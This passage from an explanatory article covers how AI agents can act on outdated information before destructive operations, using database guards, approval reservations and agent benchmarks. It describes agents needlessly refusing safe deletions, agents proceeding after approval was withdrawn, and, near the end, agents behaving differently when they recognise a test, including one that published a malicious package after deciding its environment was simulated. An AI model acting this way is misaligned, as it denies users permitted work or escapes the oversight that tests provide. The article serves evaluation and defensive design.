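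They implemented the operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and timed a second program's change to fall within the gap. Each method went through 3,520 scripted trials: 1,600 with a harmful change, 1,600 with a harmless one and 320 with none.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all trials | Harmless changes blocked | Safe completions, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
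| Check separately, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Any-change guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| Lock, check, write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The 45.5% is the share of trials with a harmful change. A separate check was no better than no check because every harmful change happened just after the check. Locking did best because it made the other program wait until the agent had finished. Safe completions also include trials in which the other program had already produced the intended result.

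The separate check did far better when changes were not deliberately timed. In another test, up to sixteen programs each made about 20 changes a second at random moments, while the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds before acting. Writing without a check was unsafe in as many as 66.0% of attempts, compared with at most 0.2% when software checked immediately before the write. A last-moment check by software therefore removes nearly all the accidental harm. A conditional write is still better for a deletion because it also works against an attacker who can time a change, and it adds very little time. The condition guard took a median of 0.19 milliseconds in the forced trials.

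Zheng and colleagues also tested the guards on 3,456 proposals from three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B. They recorded the proposals once and used the same set to test every method. The guards ranked in the same order, but when the model itself supplied the version number for a version guard, 4.9% of all decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had been given. If the model is given version 17 but writes 18, and a harmful change then moves the record to 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. When the software kept the number from its own reading, there were no unsafe writes.

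The models' stated confidence didn't help identify unsafe proposals. The three models scored between 0.41 and 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes safe proposals from unsafe ones no better than chance. Two larger models, Gemma4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, scored 0.49 and 0.53. This is unsurprising, since the models couldn't see the changes that made their proposals unsafe. A rule such as "delete without a further check if the model is at least 90% sure" therefore wouldn't protect v7.

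### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The condition guard's perfect record covers only the conditions it tests. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside those conditions:

- a new reference to a file that the agent is about to delete;
- an approval that has expired;
- a newer snapshot that somebody has already promoted;
- a credential change that is already under way;
- a worker quota that has run out.

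The condition guard let all five through in every trial. The version guard stopped three of them, because they changed the version of the record the agent was writing to. It missed the other two, the new reference and the exhausted quota, because the database stored them elsewhere. A badly written condition can be as harmful as a missing one. A guard that checked permissions against an out-of-date copy let through every action whose permission somebody had just withdrawn.

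Lists of conditions are rarely complete, so the version guard is useful even though it blocks some safe actions. By the earlier figures, a needless refusal to delete v7 wastes about 10 minutes and a wrong deletion wastes 2,400, so it makes sense to require both that v7's version hasn't changed and that nothing mounts it. For routine changes to a busy record, though, the refusals would soon become a nuisance. In the busiest random-timing test, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

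An agent can also respond to a new version of a record by rechecking the decision that relied on it. In *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has proposed an £80 refund under a £100 limit and is waiting for approval. The refund is still allowed if the limit drops to £90, but not if it drops to £50. Their system, ATR, stores the conditions behind each pending action and retests those that a change affects. In their tests, it stopped every action that was no longer justified and kept the rest, but the researchers had written the conditions themselves. When they randomly removed the link between a critical fact and the action in 10% of cases, about 10% of the unsafe actions got through.

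ShiftGuard has a similar limitation. The same researchers developed both the guard and the program that judged its results for the same sixteen operations, and chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes. The zeros in the table show that a database reliably enforces the conditions it is given, but not how often a designer would choose the right ones. The study also didn't include any frontier models, which may copy version numbers more accurately than Phi-4-mini did.

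### When the condition is in another record

Of the ShiftGuard hazards, the new reference is the most like P's mount. If the storage system keeps mounts in a separate table, P can mount v7 without changing v7's record, so neither the version guard nor the condition `mounts = 0` would detect the mount.

Zheng and colleagues tried two fixes, with 100 trials for each situation. The simpler one added "and no reference to this file exists" to the condition for deleting the file. This worked whenever the reference was already in place, but failed every time the other program had started adding a reference and hadn't finished, because the database tested the condition against the data from before the reference was added.

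The repair that always worked made both programs lock the file's record first. The deleting program had to wait for the other program, then found the new reference and stopped. The median deletion time rose only from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. However, this repair works only if every program that adds a reference takes the lock. A storage system's operators can build the lock into the mount command, but someone who builds only the agent can't.

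Two actions can also pass their own checks and do harm together. Suppose v7 and v9 hold the only two copies of some data. One agent checks that v9 exists and deletes v7, while another checks that v7 exists and deletes v9. Each agent deletes a volume that nobody else has changed. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the same fault with a shared budget of 10 credits. Two agents each see that the team has spent 9 credits, each get permission to spend one more, and together take the total to 11. If the second check had come after the first purchase, the system would have refused the second purchase. The remedy is to make both actions update something they share. For the two volumes, that could be a count of the remaining copies, which a deletion may reduce only if the count is above one.

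### After a refusal

After a guard stops a write, the agent still has to decide what to do next. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models different explanations after a refusal, in cases where retrying was never safe.

| What the agent learned | Share that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a possibly out-of-date copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
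| A condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the current record and explaining that a condition had failed. Naming the condition added a little, but less than the five percentage points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. Naming it is easy, though, and "refused: P mounts v7" is more useful to a person reading the log than "version conflict". The guard would have blocked the repeated attempts anyway, so the main benefit of the explanation is fewer wasted attempts. It may also make the agent less likely to look for another way to delete the volume.

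### What no conditional write can cover

A database can test only what it can read at the moment of writing. Suppose the agent may delete v7 only if another provider holds a copy of the data. The storage system can't examine that provider's records as part of the deletion, so the copy could disappear between the check and the deletion. Zheng and colleagues tested a permission held in a separate service. When they forced changes to happen between the check and the write, 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write because the permission disappeared after the software had checked it. With random timing, at most 0.5% did.

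Lyu, Ren and colleagues ran the same scripted case 100 times, with the refund policy changing after the check. A write that tested only the order's version went through every time, while one that also tested the policy's version never did. Testing both versions requires the database to have access to both. Otherwise, the other system has to guarantee that the condition will stay true for a while, for example by granting a reservation or a lease (a lock that expires). For v7, the agent could ask the backup provider to protect the copy from deletion for a day, confirm that the protection is active, and only then delete the volume.

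Approvals also need to stay valid until the action takes effect. If an engineer withdraws her approval for the deletion, v7 does not change, so a version guard on v7 will still pass. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that the approval service issue a single-use reservation that expires and covers one exact action. The system that carries out the action uses up the reservation in the same step.

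He tested protected publishing with agents that fixed software bugs and published the result. When the check covered only the software, all twelve publications went through even though approval had been withdrawn. With protected publishing, none did, and in eleven of the twelve cases the agents published to a staging site instead, which their instructions allowed as a fallback. In separate tasks, all five models he tested usually went ahead if nobody told them that approval had been withdrawn, even when they could have looked it up.

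These checks can catch a change only if somebody records it. If an engineer decides that she needs the data on v7 after all, no record changes until she tells somebody. P's owners may also be about to mount the volume, and a conditional write can confirm only that they haven't mounted it yet. An approval that expires within minutes leaves less time for people to change their minds. If the storage system keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours, the engineer can also recover the data within that time.

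## Testing whether an agent checks what it should

An agent that never checks whether another service mounts v7 still completes the reset whenever it guesses right. If another service uses the volume in 2% of resets, this agent succeeds in 98% of them, and a designer who measures only task success will consider it reliable. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *ACPBench* that reaching a goal doesn't necessarily show that an agent can plan.

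### Four versions of one reset

A designer can test whether an agent checks by varying whether P mounts v7 too or only S does, and whether the agent already has the full mount list or must call list_mounts(v7) to get it. In all four versions, the goal is that S has a clean volume, every production service keeps its data, and v7 is gone if no other service uses it.

| | Mount list already in view | Agent has to look it up |
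|---|---|---|
| Only S mounts v7 | Delete v7 without fetching the list again | Fetch the list, then delete v7 |
| P also mounts v7 | Leave v7 in place, give S a new volume and report why | Fetch the list, then do the same |

The versions should otherwise be identical, like the matched pairs in ShiftGuard, so that the agent can't respond to an irrelevant difference. The test should also state that the list covers every account and that the storage system allows no new mounts until the reset is over. Without these assurances, a sensible agent would fetch the list again.

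The agent can't distinguish the two versions in the right-hand column until it fetches the list. If it tends to delete without checking, it will do so about equally often in both, but the deletion will be a visible failure only in the version with P. The test should run on a copy of the storage system, and an attempt to delete v7 while P mounts it should count as harmful even if the system refuses.

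### Three rates to report together

- Harmful actions: of the trials in which P mounts v7, the share in which the agent tries to delete it.
- Needless refusals: of the trials in which only S mounts v7, the share in which the agent leaves it in place.
- Needless checks: of the trials in which the list is already in view, the share in which the agent fetches it again.

Any one of these is easy to reduce to zero. For example, an agent that never deletes anything does no harm, and one that never looks anything up makes no needless checks.

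Suppose a hasty agent and a timid agent each go through 100 trials of each version of the test. The hasty agent follows the list when it can already see it, but never fetches it. The timid agent always fetches the list, even when it already has it, and then refuses half of the safe deletions.

| | Hasty agent | Timid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Harmful actions | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 of 200 |
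| Needless refusals | 0 of 200 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Needless checks | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 (100%) |

In real use, the four versions wouldn't be equally common. If the agents always had to look up the mounts, and another service used the volume 2% of the time, the hasty agent would succeed in 98% of resets and the timid one in 51%. But by the earlier figures for v7, the hasty agent would lose an average of 48 minutes per reset and the timid one about 6, so a designer who went by task success would choose the wrong agent.

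Needless checks can also lower task success. In *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026), each check uses one of the agent's limited steps without advancing the task. With a tight limit, an agent may fail because it checked too much or too little, and its success rate won't show which.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent does harm with probability h in each trial where harm is possible. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − h)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of h that makes this chance 5%:

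(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 trials with no harmful action show only, with 95% confidence, that the rate of harm is below about 1%. With one harmful action in the 300, that upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

Only trials in which the agent could have done harm count towards n. Among 300 ordinary resets, another service would be using the volume in about six, and if the agent made no harmful attempt in those six, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 39%. Building trials in which P mounts v7 is much quicker than waiting for them to occur. If the agent attempts the deletion in under 1% of the built trials, and such mounts occur in 2% of real resets, it will attempt a harmful deletion in fewer than 1 in 5,000 real resets, provided that the built trials resemble the real cases.

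The trials must also be independent. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, they provide little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound is close to 10%.

### Tests of knowing a precondition

ACPBench tests whether a language model can tell when an action is possible. Its yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions come from formal descriptions of 13 planning domains, so software can prove which answers are correct. In a domain where people swap items, for example, Zoe has a guitar and Dave has ice skates, and the model has to decide whether they can trade them. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 87.3% on the multiple-choice questions, which also cover other planning skills, such as predicting an action's effects.

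*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version that drops the answer options. One task is to list every action that is possible in a given state. The best of 15 models, again o1-preview, gave the exact list 44% of the time, and partial credit would raise its score to 57%. Another task is to find the first action in a plan whose preconditions don't hold. On that task, o1-mini scored 78% and o1-preview only 26%, although most of o1-preview's wrong answers were off by just one step. These results describe old models, and the researchers capped most answers at 1,000 tokens, which may have cut some reasoning short.

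When DeepSeek V3 received the formal action descriptions along with the plain-English ones, its score for listing possible actions rose from 21% to 32%.

Both benchmarks test knowledge of preconditions by giving the model a full description of the situation and a question to answer. A model could answer every question correctly and still, as an agent, delete v7 without looking up its mounts.

### Tests of acting on it

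*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant knows that a remembered fact about its user has changed, and whether it acts on the change. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. One question asks whether the user still cycles to work. Another takes the cycling for granted and requests a bicycle maintenance plan. A third requests a commuting plan for the week, so the model has to apply the change without being reminded of it. The best model got 55.2% of all the questions right, and models often retrieved the new information but failed to act on it. The equivalent for v7 would be an engineer's remark that invoices now come from data on that volume, which doesn't mention mounts but implies that a production service uses the volume. But *STALE* tests what a model does with a conversation, and the model has no live system to consult.

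*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) does use live systems, in a simulated workplace where a value changes after the agent has seen it. In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment, and the session moves to another location before the agent confirms. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in 0 of 16 trials without extra information, in 2 with a reminder to verify the location and a link to the record, and in 15 when the confirmation page displayed the new location. The model could use the new location when it was displayed but rarely found it by looking. Some of the gain may have come from needing fewer actions, since the agent was limited to 48.

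In a second task, the agent approves an insurance claim after the policy's limit has changed. Opus 5 looked up the policy again without help and approved the right amount in all ten trials. When the approval page displayed the current policy, Claude Sonnet 5's successes rose from one to nine and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's from none to five. Opus 5 may have checked in this task but not in the clinic task because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar hint. A good result in one task is therefore weak evidence about another. Even within the insurance task, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

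*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into tools instead. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks, each with a fault-free version and four faulty ones. The fault is either an explicit error or a plausible wrong result, and it affects either one call or every call to the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the fault-free tasks, 49% with a one-off explicit error, and about 6% with wrong results, whether one-off or on every call. A prompt that warned of faulty tools and suggested ways to recover raised the completion rate with wrong results to between 25% and 28%.

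Among the six open-weight models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success when there were no faults, but only 5 points in recovery from faults. A rising success rate may therefore be weak evidence that an agent checks what its tools return.

ToolMaze also measures wasted calls. If an agent could have recovered in four calls but took eight, its recovery cost is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. Counting starts at the faulty result, so the metric doesn't measure needless checks when nothing is wrong.

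Some of the failures may come from a flaw in the benchmark. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), when a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, ToolMaze ran only the first but kept the whole reply in the transcript. The model then continued as if all the calls had run. The flaw also affected fault-free tasks, so it probably doesn't explain most of the drop from 77% to 6%.

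*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes the situation or the available tools partway through each of 227 tasks. For instance, ticket prices may shift while the agent is buying the cheapest flight. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent passes those only if it recognises this and tells the user. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 35.4% overall. Common errors included acting on out-of-date information and not verifying the result after changing plans. The overall score doesn't separate agents that missed the change from those that noticed it but couldn't find a new plan.

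None of these benchmarks measures the three rates. EnvOS comes closest to supplying the data for them, because it includes control trials with no relevant change and records when an agent goes back to the source.

### Judging a finished run

Before scoring a run, an evaluator has to check that the test worked. Kadu and colleagues can exclude and replace a run if the model never received the information it was supposed to, but they count it as a failure if the agent merely ran out of actions. They score the outcome from the application's database, not from the agent's report. They also keep separate logs of what the application sent and what reached the model, though neither log can show that the model understood what it received.

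They also tested their grading on deliberately damaged records. In a set generated outside their own pipeline, the grading caught 25 of 39 damaged records, while simple log checks caught 4.

For the reset, a program can check the log to see whether the agent fetched the full list before trying to delete v7. It can also query the storage system to see whether P still has its data. It is harder to write a rule for judging whether the agent adequately explained why it left v7 in place.

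Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, divide the work along these lines. Their system starts from a written workflow, in which a language model has labelled each step with preconditions and expected results. Lean, a proof assistant, then verifies that earlier steps supply what later ones need. This proof assumes that whenever a step's preconditions hold, the model can carry out the step and produce the expected results. After a run, the system tests the conditions against what actually happened, in one of three ways:

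- Lean evaluates conditions with an exact definition, such as whether some data has the required structure.
- Other programs test conditions outside Lean's reach, such as whether a web address works.
- A language model judges conditions that exist only in words, such as whether there is enough evidence that a bug fix is complete.

Across 12 workflows with 1,460 conditions, Lean or another program could check 1,302, or 89%. The other 158 needed a model's judgement.

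A program can correctly check a condition that is itself wrong. The researchers reviewed the 1,460 conditions by hand and found 36 mistakes, of which 34 were too permissive, mostly in preconditions. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed. For v7, though, a single permissive precondition could be disastrous, because "v7 exists" would pass in a run that destroyed P's data. Lean, like any validator, also can't establish that the mount list is complete.

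A model's judgement is a poor substitute for these checks. GPT-5.5 rated six of the coding workflows and gave the three that had failed Lean's verification an average score of 5.7, compared with 3.3 for the three that had passed. Yet the workflows that passed solved 58% of a set of hard programming problems, averaged over five models, while those that failed solved 43%. An evaluator who relies on a model for the remaining 11% of conditions should have a person review a sample of its verdicts.

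### When the agent can tell that it is a test

The 3/n bound covers only trials like the ones in the test. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in real work, and running more trials of the same kind won't correct for that.

The rate of harmful actions in a test could be higher or lower than the rate in real use. An agent that suspects it is being tested may check more than usual, much as Sonnet 4.6 handled wrong results better after a warning about faulty tools. But an agent that believes the environment is fake may take less care, because if it thinks v7 is fake too, it has little reason to protect it. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package after concluding that the internet was simulated.

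An agent may recognise a test even when the answers are hidden. Kadu and colleagues run the model under a separate user account and test whether it can reach the evaluator's files, but it could still recognise an artificial workplace. A designer can run the four versions of the reset twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a volume called test-volume-1, and once with a realistic copy of the company's own records. If the rates differ, the agent is responding to the signs, and neither set of rates is a safe guide to real use. Matching rates are only mildly reassuring, because the agent may have recognised both runs as tests.

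Real work provides better evidence than tests. The logs show how often the agent looked up the mounts before a real deletion, whether or not the deletion did harm. If it looked first in 99% of the test trials that required it but in only 80% of comparable real deletions, the test overstated how often the agent checks. The company can also have software hold each real deletion, look up the mounts itself, and block the deletion if it would do harm. Counting the blocked deletions shows how often the agent would have done harm, without the company losing any data.
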